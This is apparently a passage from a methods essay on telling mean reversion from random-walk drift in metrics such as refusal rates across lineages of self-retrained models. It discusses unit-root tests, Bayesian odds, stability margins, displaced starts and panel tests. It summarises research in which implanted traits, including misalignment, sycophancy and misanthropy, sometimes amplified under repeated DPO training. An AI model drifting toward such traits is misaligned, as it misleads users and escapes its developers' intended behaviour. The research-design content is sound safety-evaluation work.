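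For 100 readings with ρ = 0.85 and a trend in the regression, the ordinary test at the 5 per cent level has a power of 26 per cent. Raising the level to 31 per cent increases the power to 78 per cent and reduces the average chance of a wrong decision from about 40 to 27 per cent. Kim and Choi recommend levels between 20 and 40 per cent for the sample sizes economists commonly have.

The method makes the best use of a weak test, but it cannot supply missing information. Kim and Choi's 2015 working paper of the same title gives a formula for the best significance level based on the scaled distance c. For the ordinary test with a constant, neutral assumptions and 20 generations with ρ = 0.9, the formula gives about 55 per cent. At that level, the evaluator would reject more than half of all true random walks. In the closest case they simulated, with c = 4, the best level was also 55 per cent,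 and the decision was still wrong 39 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

In safety work, a false rejection and a missed rejection are also unlikely to be equally harmful. An evaluator who wrongly concludes that a refusal rate reverts to its mean may stop measuring it while it wanders. If she misses real reversion, the main result is some unnecessary evaluations. Kim and Choi accept that conventional significance levels make sense when a false rejection does much more harm, or when a unit root was likely to begin with. An evaluator might reasonably keep the 5 per cent level and accept that the test will seldom reject.

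#### Calculate Bayesian odds

A Bayesian analyst calculates how probable a unit root is, given the data. She multiplies the prior odds of a unit root by the ratio of the data's probability under a unit root to its probability under reversion, where the latter is averaged over the values of ρ she considers possible. The resulting odds apply directly to the hypotheses, and they stay close to the prior odds when the series is uninformative.

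Christopher Sims and Harald Uhlig argued in 1991 that a Bayesian approach avoids the nonstandard distributions of unit-root testing. If the analyst considers all values of ρ equally likely in advance and the disturbances are normal, her updated beliefs about ρ follow a bell curve centred on the least-squares estimate, even when that estimate is close to 1. The Dickey–Fuller distribution doesn't describe these beliefs, because it shows how estimates would vary across hypothetical repeated samples with ρ fixed at 1, while she is inferring an unknown ρ from a single estimate.

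Peter Phillips argued in reply the same year that a flat prior biases the result towards stationarity in this model, because it ignores the fact that series with a large ρ carry far more information about ρ than others do. He proposed a prior that gives more weight to large values, which made unit roots look more plausible in American data. But his prior depends on the length of the series and puts a lot of weight on values above 1, where deviations grow.

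With 20 generations, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the long-run level is known and the estimate of ρ is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.13. If the analyst starts with even odds between a unit root and reversion, and spreads the reverting values evenly between 0 and 1, the odds stay even. If she spreads them between 0.8 and 1, the odds become 2.3 to 1 in favour of reversion, because she no longer gives weight to fast reversion that is inconsistent with the data.

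Faust (1993), in *Near Observational Equivalence and Unit Root Processes*, raises a deeper objection, which is that for any prior, there are others that make the same predictions about the data but lead to arbitrarily different probabilities of a unit root. If an analyst moved her prior belief from a stationary process to a nearly identical one with a tiny random-walk component, her forecasts would hardly change, but her probability of a unit root would. Bayesian odds therefore cannot settle the general question of whether a series has a unit root, but they are useful for comparing specific processes that the analyst has reason to consider, such as an autoregression with a half-life under ten generations and a pure random walk.

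#### State a margin

The evaluator can also decide in advance how much persistence she will tolerate. For example, she might count a refusal rate as stable if its half-life is at most ten generations, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.933 or less. She then calculates a confidence interval for ρ with a method that stays valid near a unit root, such as the grid bootstrap. If the whole interval lies below 0.933, she concludes that the refusal rate is stable by her definition. If the whole interval lies above 0.933, she concludes that the rate is too persistent. If the interval contains 0.933, she cannot conclude either.

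With a confidence interval for ρ, values of 0.999 and 1 lead to much the same conclusion, as they should for most practical decisions. *Interval-Based Hypothesis Testing and Its Applications to Economics and Finance* opens with the remark that interesting hypotheses are "neighbourhoods, not points". An interval also shows how imprecise the estimate is, which a bare test result does not. In *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in macroeconomic time series*, 111 yearly readings of American consumer prices gave a 90 per cent interval from 0.901 to 1.037. The half-life could therefore be just under seven years, or there could be no half-life because ρ is 1 or more.

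With a short lineage, the evaluator will usually be unable to decide. Showing that ρ is below 0.933 takes at least as much evidence as showing that it is below 1. The margin is also a judgement, and if she sets it after seeing the interval, she can get whichever answer she likes.

A half-life can also miss a small permanent component. In the refusal example, a random walk with steps of 0.3 points would typically add only 1.3 points of movement in 20 generations, which ordinary fluctuations would largely hide. Over 400 generations it would add 6 points. She can guard against this by defining the margin as a change in the score over a stated horizon that is close to the length of the run.

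Blough estimated the persistence of shocks to American output per head at different horizons. The 95 per cent interval for the remaining effect of a shock of 1 ran from about 0.7 to 1.8 after eight quarters, and from about 0.25 to 2 after 20 quarters. These intervals are wide, but they cover what someone planning for that horizon would want to know. For a safety evaluation, a stated margin seems the best of the three methods, mainly because it allows "undecided" as a result.

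### Reading a result from 20 generations

Suppose an evaluator considers a random walk and reversion with ρ = 0.9 equally likely, and the ordinary Dickey–Fuller test does not reject a unit root in 20 generations. The probability of this result is 95 per cent if the score follows a random walk and at least 88 per cent if it reverts. Her probability of a random walk should therefore rise from 50 to at most 52 per cent. Even if the alternative were reversion with a half-life of one generation, it would rise only to about 60 per cent. It would be a mistake to report such a result as evidence of a random walk, because it mostly reflects the length of the run.

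A rejection can be more informative than a non-rejection. Against a half-life of one generation, the test's power with 20 pairs is roughly 40 per cent, eight times its nominal size, so a rejection would raise the probability of reversion from 50 to nearly 90 per cent. Against ρ = 0.9, it would raise it to 71 per cent at most. Both figures assume that the test rejects a random walk only 5 per cent of the time. If measurement noise, the limits of the scale or shrinking process noise makes the test reject random walks as often as reverting scores, a rejection is no evidence of reversion. The simulated random walks that set her threshold therefore need the same noise and limits as her metric.

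## How many generations and lineages a decisive answer takes

Macroeconomists have only one history of American output to study, but someone who trains models can produce several lineages. If she saves the weights of generation zero, she can start a second lineage from them with new random seeds. She can also change the starting model and see whether the difference lasts over later generations.

Either experiment can reveal more about ρ than one long series. If ρ is 0.95 (a half-life of 13.5 generations), a single lineage needs about 270 generations before the ordinary Dickey–Fuller test has an even chance of rejecting a unit root. With ten well-placed lineages of 20 generations each, detecting mean reversion is nearly certain. This takes 200 retrainings in total, and the lineages can run in parallel.

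### Replicate lineages from one start

Lineages that start from the same model with different seeds spread apart. After t generations, the variance between them is qt for a random walk and q(1 − ρ²ᵗ)/(1 − ρ²) under reversion. With ρ = 0.95, the variance after 20 generations is 20q for a random walk and 8.9q under reversion. The analyst can estimate q from how much the lineages' single-generation changes differ.

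This comparison cancels anything that moves all the lineages equally, so the analyst doesn't need to know μ or decide whether to fit a common trend. Such shared movement can be large. When Liu and Han gave every generation new seeds, five of their eight models still drifted slowly. In every self-trained run of those five, perplexity after three generations was between 1.33 and about 2 times its starting value. A rise that every run shares is either a trend or a return to a distant level, and the spread between runs excludes it in both cases.

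This design estimates variance poorly when there are few lineages. With ten, the standard error is 47 per cent of the variance. An analyst who knows q and compares only the final spread with 20q will detect ρ = 0.95 about 41 per cent of the time with ten lineages, and needs about 23 to reach 80 per cent. Using the scores from every generation raises the power with ten lineages to roughly 50 per cent.

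Measurement noise adds the same amount, r, to the recorded variance at every generation. In the earlier refusal example, where r = 8q, the recorded variance of a random walk would grow from 9q after one generation to 28q after twenty. This is only about a threefold increase, so a researcher should first subtract r from both values to recover the twentyfold increase expected of a random walk.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* followed five lineages for ten generations. The average divergence between them (zero for identical distributions) fell from 0.042 to 0.019, which the paper interprets as convergence to a shared attractor. The decline is evidence against lineages drifting freely, and against a loop that freezes each lineage at a different place.

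However, the texts also lost variety over the ten generations, which may explain some of the fall, because two samples from a small repertoire tend to look more alike than two from a large one. The lineages also differed only in their seeds, so we can't tell from them whether lineages that started elsewhere would end up in the same place.

### Displaced starts

Applying the autoregression k times gives

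x(k) = μ + ρᵏ(x(0) − μ) + accumulated noise

Suppose an analyst starts several lineages at different scores, runs each for k generations, and regresses the final scores on the starting scores. The expected slope is ρᵏ under mean reversion and 1 under a random walk.

Take ρ = 0.95 and k = 20 again, with ten lineages. Half start 10 process-noise standard deviations above the suspected level and half start 10 below it. For a refusal rate with process noise of 2 points and a level of 60 per cent, those starts are 80 and 40 per cent. The expected slope is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. Under a random walk, its standard error is the square root of the final variance divided by the sum of squared starting deviations:

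√(20q / (10 × 100q)) = 0.14

The expected slope is therefore about four and a half standard errors below 1.

The problems with the Dickey–Fuller distribution also disappear, because the experimenter chose the regressor scores before any disturbance occurred. With normal disturbances, the t-ratio for testing a slope of 1 follows Student's distribution under the null, and the estimated slope has no downward bias.

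The next table shows the power of a one-sided 5 per cent test with ρ = 0.95 and 20 generations. Half the lineages start above the level and half below it, and the analyst estimates the noise from the scatter around the line.

| Displacement, in noise standard deviations | 4 lineages | 6 lineages | 10 lineages | 20 lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 93% | over 99% |
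| 3 | 23% | 37% | 58% | 87% |
| 2 | 15% | 22% | 34% | 58% |

Halving the displacement reduces precision as much as dividing the number of lineages by four. Slower reversion also reduces power. With ten lineages displaced by 10 standard deviations, power is about 82 per cent for ρ = 0.98 and 36 per cent for ρ = 0.99. Shorter runs can still have high power. For ρ = 0.95, ten lineages with the same displacement would reach about 94 per cent after five generations.

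Measurement noise does much less harm than in the Dickey–Fuller test. With r = 8q, errors in the starting scores lower the slope of a random walk from 1 to about 0.93. The analyst can avoid this bias by dividing the difference between the two groups' final averages by the difference between their starting averages.

Rejecting a random walk still leaves the half-life uncertain. In the example with ten lineages and a slope of 0.36, a typical 95 per cent interval for the half-life runs from about 7 to 25 generations. An evaluator who had set a stability margin of ten generations would know that the score reverts, but not whether it reverts fast enough.

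### Transmission chains from twenty texts

Perez and colleagues used displaced starts in their telephone-game experiment, in which unchanged models passed texts along a chain. They started from 20 texts written by people, made up of ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. The texts varied widely in toxicity (rated by a classifier), positivity (scored with a word list), reading difficulty (scored with an index based on sentence length and difficult words) and length in characters.

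Each chain's task was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. Six models ran each task from each starting text five times, with different seeds, for 50 steps per chain, making 1,800 chains in total. For each model, task and score, the researchers fitted their line to 100 chains and took one minus its slope as the attractor's strength.

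All 72 regressions implied an attractor. Random walks would give slopes above 1 about half the time, so chance probably doesn't explain 72 such results. The limits of the scales may have contributed to some of them. The table shows how attractor strength varied by task and score.

| Stronger attraction | Weaker attraction | Difference in strength (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
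| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |

Tasks that left the model more freedom produced stronger attraction. To check this, Perez and colleagues varied their instructions to Llama 3 8B from making "very minor" changes to a text to making "radical" ones. Attraction in every score except length grew with the freedom allowed. The larger Llama 3 model and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than three of the other models. The estimates for Llama 3 8B hardly changed with 100 starting texts instead of 20.

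#### What a slope near zero leaves unknown

The slope after 50 steps, ρ⁵⁰, is 0.08 for ρ = 0.95, 0.005 for ρ = 0.9 and practically zero for ρ = 0.5, so the strengths are 0.92, 0.995 and 1. If the estimated slope is zero and its interval reaches up to 0.1, the half-life could be anything up to 15 steps, and the chain may equally have stopped depending on its starting text at the first step.

Weaker attraction is ambiguous in a different way. A strength of 0.3 means a slope of 0.7, which could come from a steady pull with a half-life of 97 steps that would eventually remove the whole initial difference. But the slope would also be 0.7 if the first model removed 30 per cent of the difference and nothing changed after that.

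Slopes at earlier steps can distinguish these cases. Under a steady pull, the slope after 50 steps should equal the fifth power of the slope after ten steps. In a similar check, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first ten steps, compared them with the texts after 50, and judged by eye that the match was good.

A straight line can hide more complicated endings, as with the two basins described earlier. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing often ended in a cycle between two versions of a text. Comparing steps 49 and 50 would reveal such a cycle. The paper also describes loops that turned text into images and back, in which 700 runs ended in 12 dominant visual motifs.

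These results apply to text passing through models that never change. Perez and colleagues found that base models and their fine-tuned versions had different attractors for length and difficulty. Retraining at every generation could therefore move an attractor while the lineage is approaching it.

### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues implanted a trait in a starting model, then in each cycle had the current model generate training data and trained the next model on it. The seven traits were mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious faith in luck, sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misanthropy. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 prompts per trait from 1 to 100. The researchers called a run *amplification* if the score at cycle 4 or later was ever at least 15 points above the starting model's.

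They trained the model in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on conversations, synthetic document fine-tuning on free-form documents, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained it to prefer one answer over another.

With the first two methods, traits mostly faded or stayed level. Documents amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials. Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. With conversations, faith in luck grew when the researchers used 24 examples to implant it and 30 or 40 generated examples per cycle, but it fell almost to zero by cycle 6 when they used 26 examples to implant it.

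#### What fading and persistence suggest about ρ

Fading suggests a ρ below 1 and a level near the base model's behaviour. This is plausible because most of these lineages restarted from the base model at every cycle. A small training set changes a fresh base model only a little, which may explain why traits persisted better with 250 or 1,000 generated examples per cycle than with a few dozen. In the toy Gaussian loop, more data reduced q but did not change ρ. In these lineages, the amount of data probably affects ρ too.

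In some runs, bliss lasted for 20 cycles. Suppose such a run moved at most a tenth of the way back to the base model in that time. If it was reverting to the base model, ρ was at least 0.995 and the half-life at least 130 cycles. But a flat series is also consistent with the high score being an attractor itself, with a much shorter half-life around it.

The sweeps by Roe and colleagues could help to distinguish ρ near 1 from an attractor. They chose the number of implanting examples so that the starting models reached five different trait scores, from 5 to 80. An analyst could regress the later scores on these starting scores, separately for each amount of generated data. The results would point to ρ near 1 if the scores stayed apart, and to an attractor if they converged.

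The 12 amplifications in 270 trials are weak evidence about ρ by themselves, because a random walk with process noise of about 3.4 points would cross the 15-point threshold about as often over six cycles. The random walk would also fall by 15 points equally often if it started far enough from the bottom of the scale, so counting such falls would be a simple check for a downward pull.

#### Reruns from the same model

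To test whether amplification was repeatable, Roe and colleagues reran some of the conversation cases ten times each. They kept the implanted starting model and the settings but changed the later random seeds. Faith in luck amplified in 0 of 10 reruns and sycophancy in 5 of 10. Two cases of hopelessness amplified in 8 of 10 and 6 of 10 reruns. Across all such reruns, 43 of 170 amplified.

These lineages are replicates from one start. The researchers picked the original cases because the trait had grown, so 0 of 10 suggests the first result for luck was a rare chance outcome. The even split for sycophancy suggests a threshold, with the score moving away from its starting value in some lineages and fading in others. Near such a threshold, ρ would be above 1 even if the score reverts at both ends of the scale, so a single ρ would describe the trait poorly. But ten short series cannot rule out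 a random walk with large steps.

When the researchers also retrained the starting model, only 1 of 170 reruns amplified the trait. This probably reflects the starting models more than the later training. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 implanting examples moved the trait score from the 5 per cent threshold to the 40 per cent one, so a retrained starting model could easily fail to acquire the trait, leaving nothing to amplify.

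#### The exception

Traits grew reliably under DPO when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights. The training rewarded the latest model's answers over the initial model's, so the push away from the initial model continued as the trait grew. This could make ρ greater than 1, but a steady upward trend could produce the same rise. In some runs the score reached an extreme and stopped, but a ceiling could cause this too.

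Scores for luck and bliss grew strongly, those for misanthropy moderately and those for misalignment very little. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one restarted configuration where scores rose, they stopped rising after the second cycle. This would be expected if training had moved the attractor upwards and the score had then settled there.

Carrying weights forward is not enough by itself to make traits grow. Roe and colleagues tried it with documents and found no significant amplification.

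High scores also need checking against the model's answers. In one run, the judge gave the model nearly the maximum score for luck when its answers had become mostly strings of emojis, so the score no longer measured a recognisable belief.

### A pull that exists only at a distance

A displaced start tests for a pull only at the distance the experimenter chose. If developers immediately return any refusal rate outside the earlier band of 40 to 80 per cent to the nearer edge, lineages that start at 30 and 90 per cent will move to the edges and then wander within the band. With process noise of 2 points, the expected slope of the final rate on the starting rate is about 0.47 after 20 generations. This would suggest a half-life of about 18 generations, although a score inside the band has no half-life because nothing pulls it back.

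A second group of lineages with a smaller displacement can test whether one linear rule holds throughout, since both groups should then have the same slope. This test needs many lineages, because even 20 lineages displaced by 3 standard deviations detect ρ = 0.95 only 87 per cent of the time. Replicates that start at the suspected level can add some evidence about what happens near it.

How an experimenter creates the displacement may also matter. A trait implanted with a few dozen examples could fade quickly because the model learned it superficially, while an equally large deviation that built up over many generations might last. The experimenter could instead let replicate lineages spread naturally and continue only the highest and lowest. She then has to measure the chosen models again before continuing, because their extreme readings partly reflect measurement errors that will not recur.

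### Lineages that share more than a starting score

The power calculations above assume that disturbances are independent across lineages. If the experimenter starts five lineages from one high-scoring model, any peculiarity of that model affects all five. A correlation of 0.3 between the disturbances within each group of five, with none between groups, would raise the standard error of the slope from 0.14 to 0.21. The contrast between 43 and 1 amplifications in 170 reruns shows how much can depend on a single starting model, so each displaced lineage should start from a separately trained model.

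A disturbance that moves every lineage by the same amount is less harmful, because it shifts the whole regression line up or down without changing the slope. A change of judge or a shared batch of new text might have this effect.

Using lineages that share a base model also limits how far the result applies. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) compared the values that models adopted in 54 runs of repeated self-modification. The average overlap in value words was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models. All five models with an available base version were closer to their own base's values than to any other model's. Many lineages from one base model can therefore give a precise estimate of that model's attractor but little information about other models.

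#### Panel unit-root tests

Economists who want more power than one series allows often combine series from many countries into a *panel*. Im, Pesaran and Shin (2023), in *Testing for unit roots in heterogeneous panels*, a reprint of their 2003 article, run a Dickey–Fuller regression on each series and average the t-ratios. The average varies less than a single ratio, so a less negative value is enough to reject a unit root. For ten independent lineages of 20 generations each, the critical value at the 5 per cent level is about −2.0, compared with −3.02 for one lineage.

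The normal approximation in that article assumes long series. In *Inference for unit roots in dynamic panels*, Harris and Tzavalis (1999) instead keep the series length fixed and let the number of series grow, which suits model lineages better. Each series has its own constant, so under the null its starting score doesn't matter. In *Testing for unit roots in panels with structural changes*, Karavias and Tzavalis (2014) extend this approach to series with breaks and with disturbances correlated over time or across series. They report that tests designed for a fixed length perform better in short panels than tests designed for long ones.

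The next table compares ways of using the same 200 retrainings, with ρ = 0.95. The figures are rough.

| Ten lineages of 20 generations | Power |
|---|---|
| A separate, unknown level for each lineage, pooled regression | about 20% |
| One shared start, comparing only the final spread | about 40% |
| One shared start, using every generation | about 50% |
| Starts 10 noise standard deviations above and below the level | over 99% |

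A panel test is therefore most useful for lineages that already exist, such as those from published experiments, where researchers can no longer choose the starting points.

Dependence between lineages can make these tests reject true random walks too often. If ten lineages moved together exactly, their average t-ratio would vary as much as a single lineage's, and a threshold of −2.0 would reject true random walks nearly three times in ten. Subtracting the average of all lineages at each generation fully removes shared movement only if shared disturbances affect every lineage equally. If a new batch of data adds 2 points to some models and 4 to others, part of the shared movement remains.

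Pesaran (2005), in *A Simple Panel Unit Root Test*, deals with this by adding the average to each regression:

Δxᵢ(t) = aᵢ + bᵢxᵢ(t−1) + cᵢx̄(t−1) + dᵢΔx̄(t) + eᵢ(t)

Here i labels the lineage and x̄ is the average score across lineages. The coefficients cᵢ and dᵢ let a common disturbance affect each lineage differently. The test averages the t-ratios on bᵢ. In Pesaran's simulations, a version that limits the influence of extreme t-ratios had satisfactory size with only ten series of ten periods, even when the series were strongly dependent. If the regressions included a trend, adding series raised the power only when each had at least 30 periods.

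The null hypothesis is that every lineage has a unit root, and the alternative is that some fraction of them revert, so a rejection does not show that all of them revert. *A new approach for analyzing panel AR(1) series* (2015) offers tests that use information from all the series to decide whether each one reverts. In its simulations, the gain over separate t-tests was greatest for short series in fairly large panels.

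### Planning the experiment in advance

An experimenter who can choose where each lineage starts can work out beforehand whether she has the resources for a decisive answer. The order of the steps matters because each one uses numbers from earlier steps.

1. **Set the margin.** She chooses a stability margin, such as a half-life of ten generations, and the horizon over which the answer has to hold.

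2. **Fix the metric and measure its noise.** She settles the prompts, sampling settings and judge, then scores the same model several times with different seeds to estimate r. If r is larger than q turns out to be in the next step, more answers per generation will usually cost less than more lineages.

3. **Run a pilot to estimate q.** A few replicate lineages of two or three generations will do, with the measurement noise subtracted. The estimate will be rough, so she should plan for a q somewhat larger than the pilot suggests.

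4. **Choose the starts.** They should lie on both sides of the suspected level and as far out as the scale allows without touching its ends. She trains a separate starting model for each lineage. If the starting models learned from a different kind of data than later generations, the measured run begins at generation one. Some lineages should have a smaller displacement, to check for a pull that exists only at a distance.

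5. **Calculate the run length and the number of lineages.** To estimate a half-life, the best k is a little longer than the half-life she expects. For 80 per cent power in a one-sided 5 per cent test, the number of lineages is roughly N = 6.2V/(d²g²). Here V is the variance of the final reading in units of q, including measurement noise, d is the displacement in process-noise standard deviations, and g is the gap between the slope at the margin and the slope she expects. With a margin of ten generations, an expected ρ of 0.9 and k = 10, the two slopes are 0.50 and 0.35. If d is 10 and measurement noise is negligible, the formula gives 12 or 13 lineages, and estimating the noise from so few raises this to about 14. With d = 5 she needs about 50.

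6. **Simulate the whole plan.** She generates artificial lineages with ρ = 1, at the margin, and at the value she expects, all with the real scale limits and measurement noise. Lineages at the margin should pass as stable no more than 5 per cent of the time. If even the simulated experiments usually end undecided, she should change the plan before training anything.

7. **Write down the analysis, then run it.** This includes the generation at which she will calculate the slope, the treatment of failed runs, and the result that will count as undecided. Every request in every lineage gets its own seed, and she saves the weights and answers from each generation.
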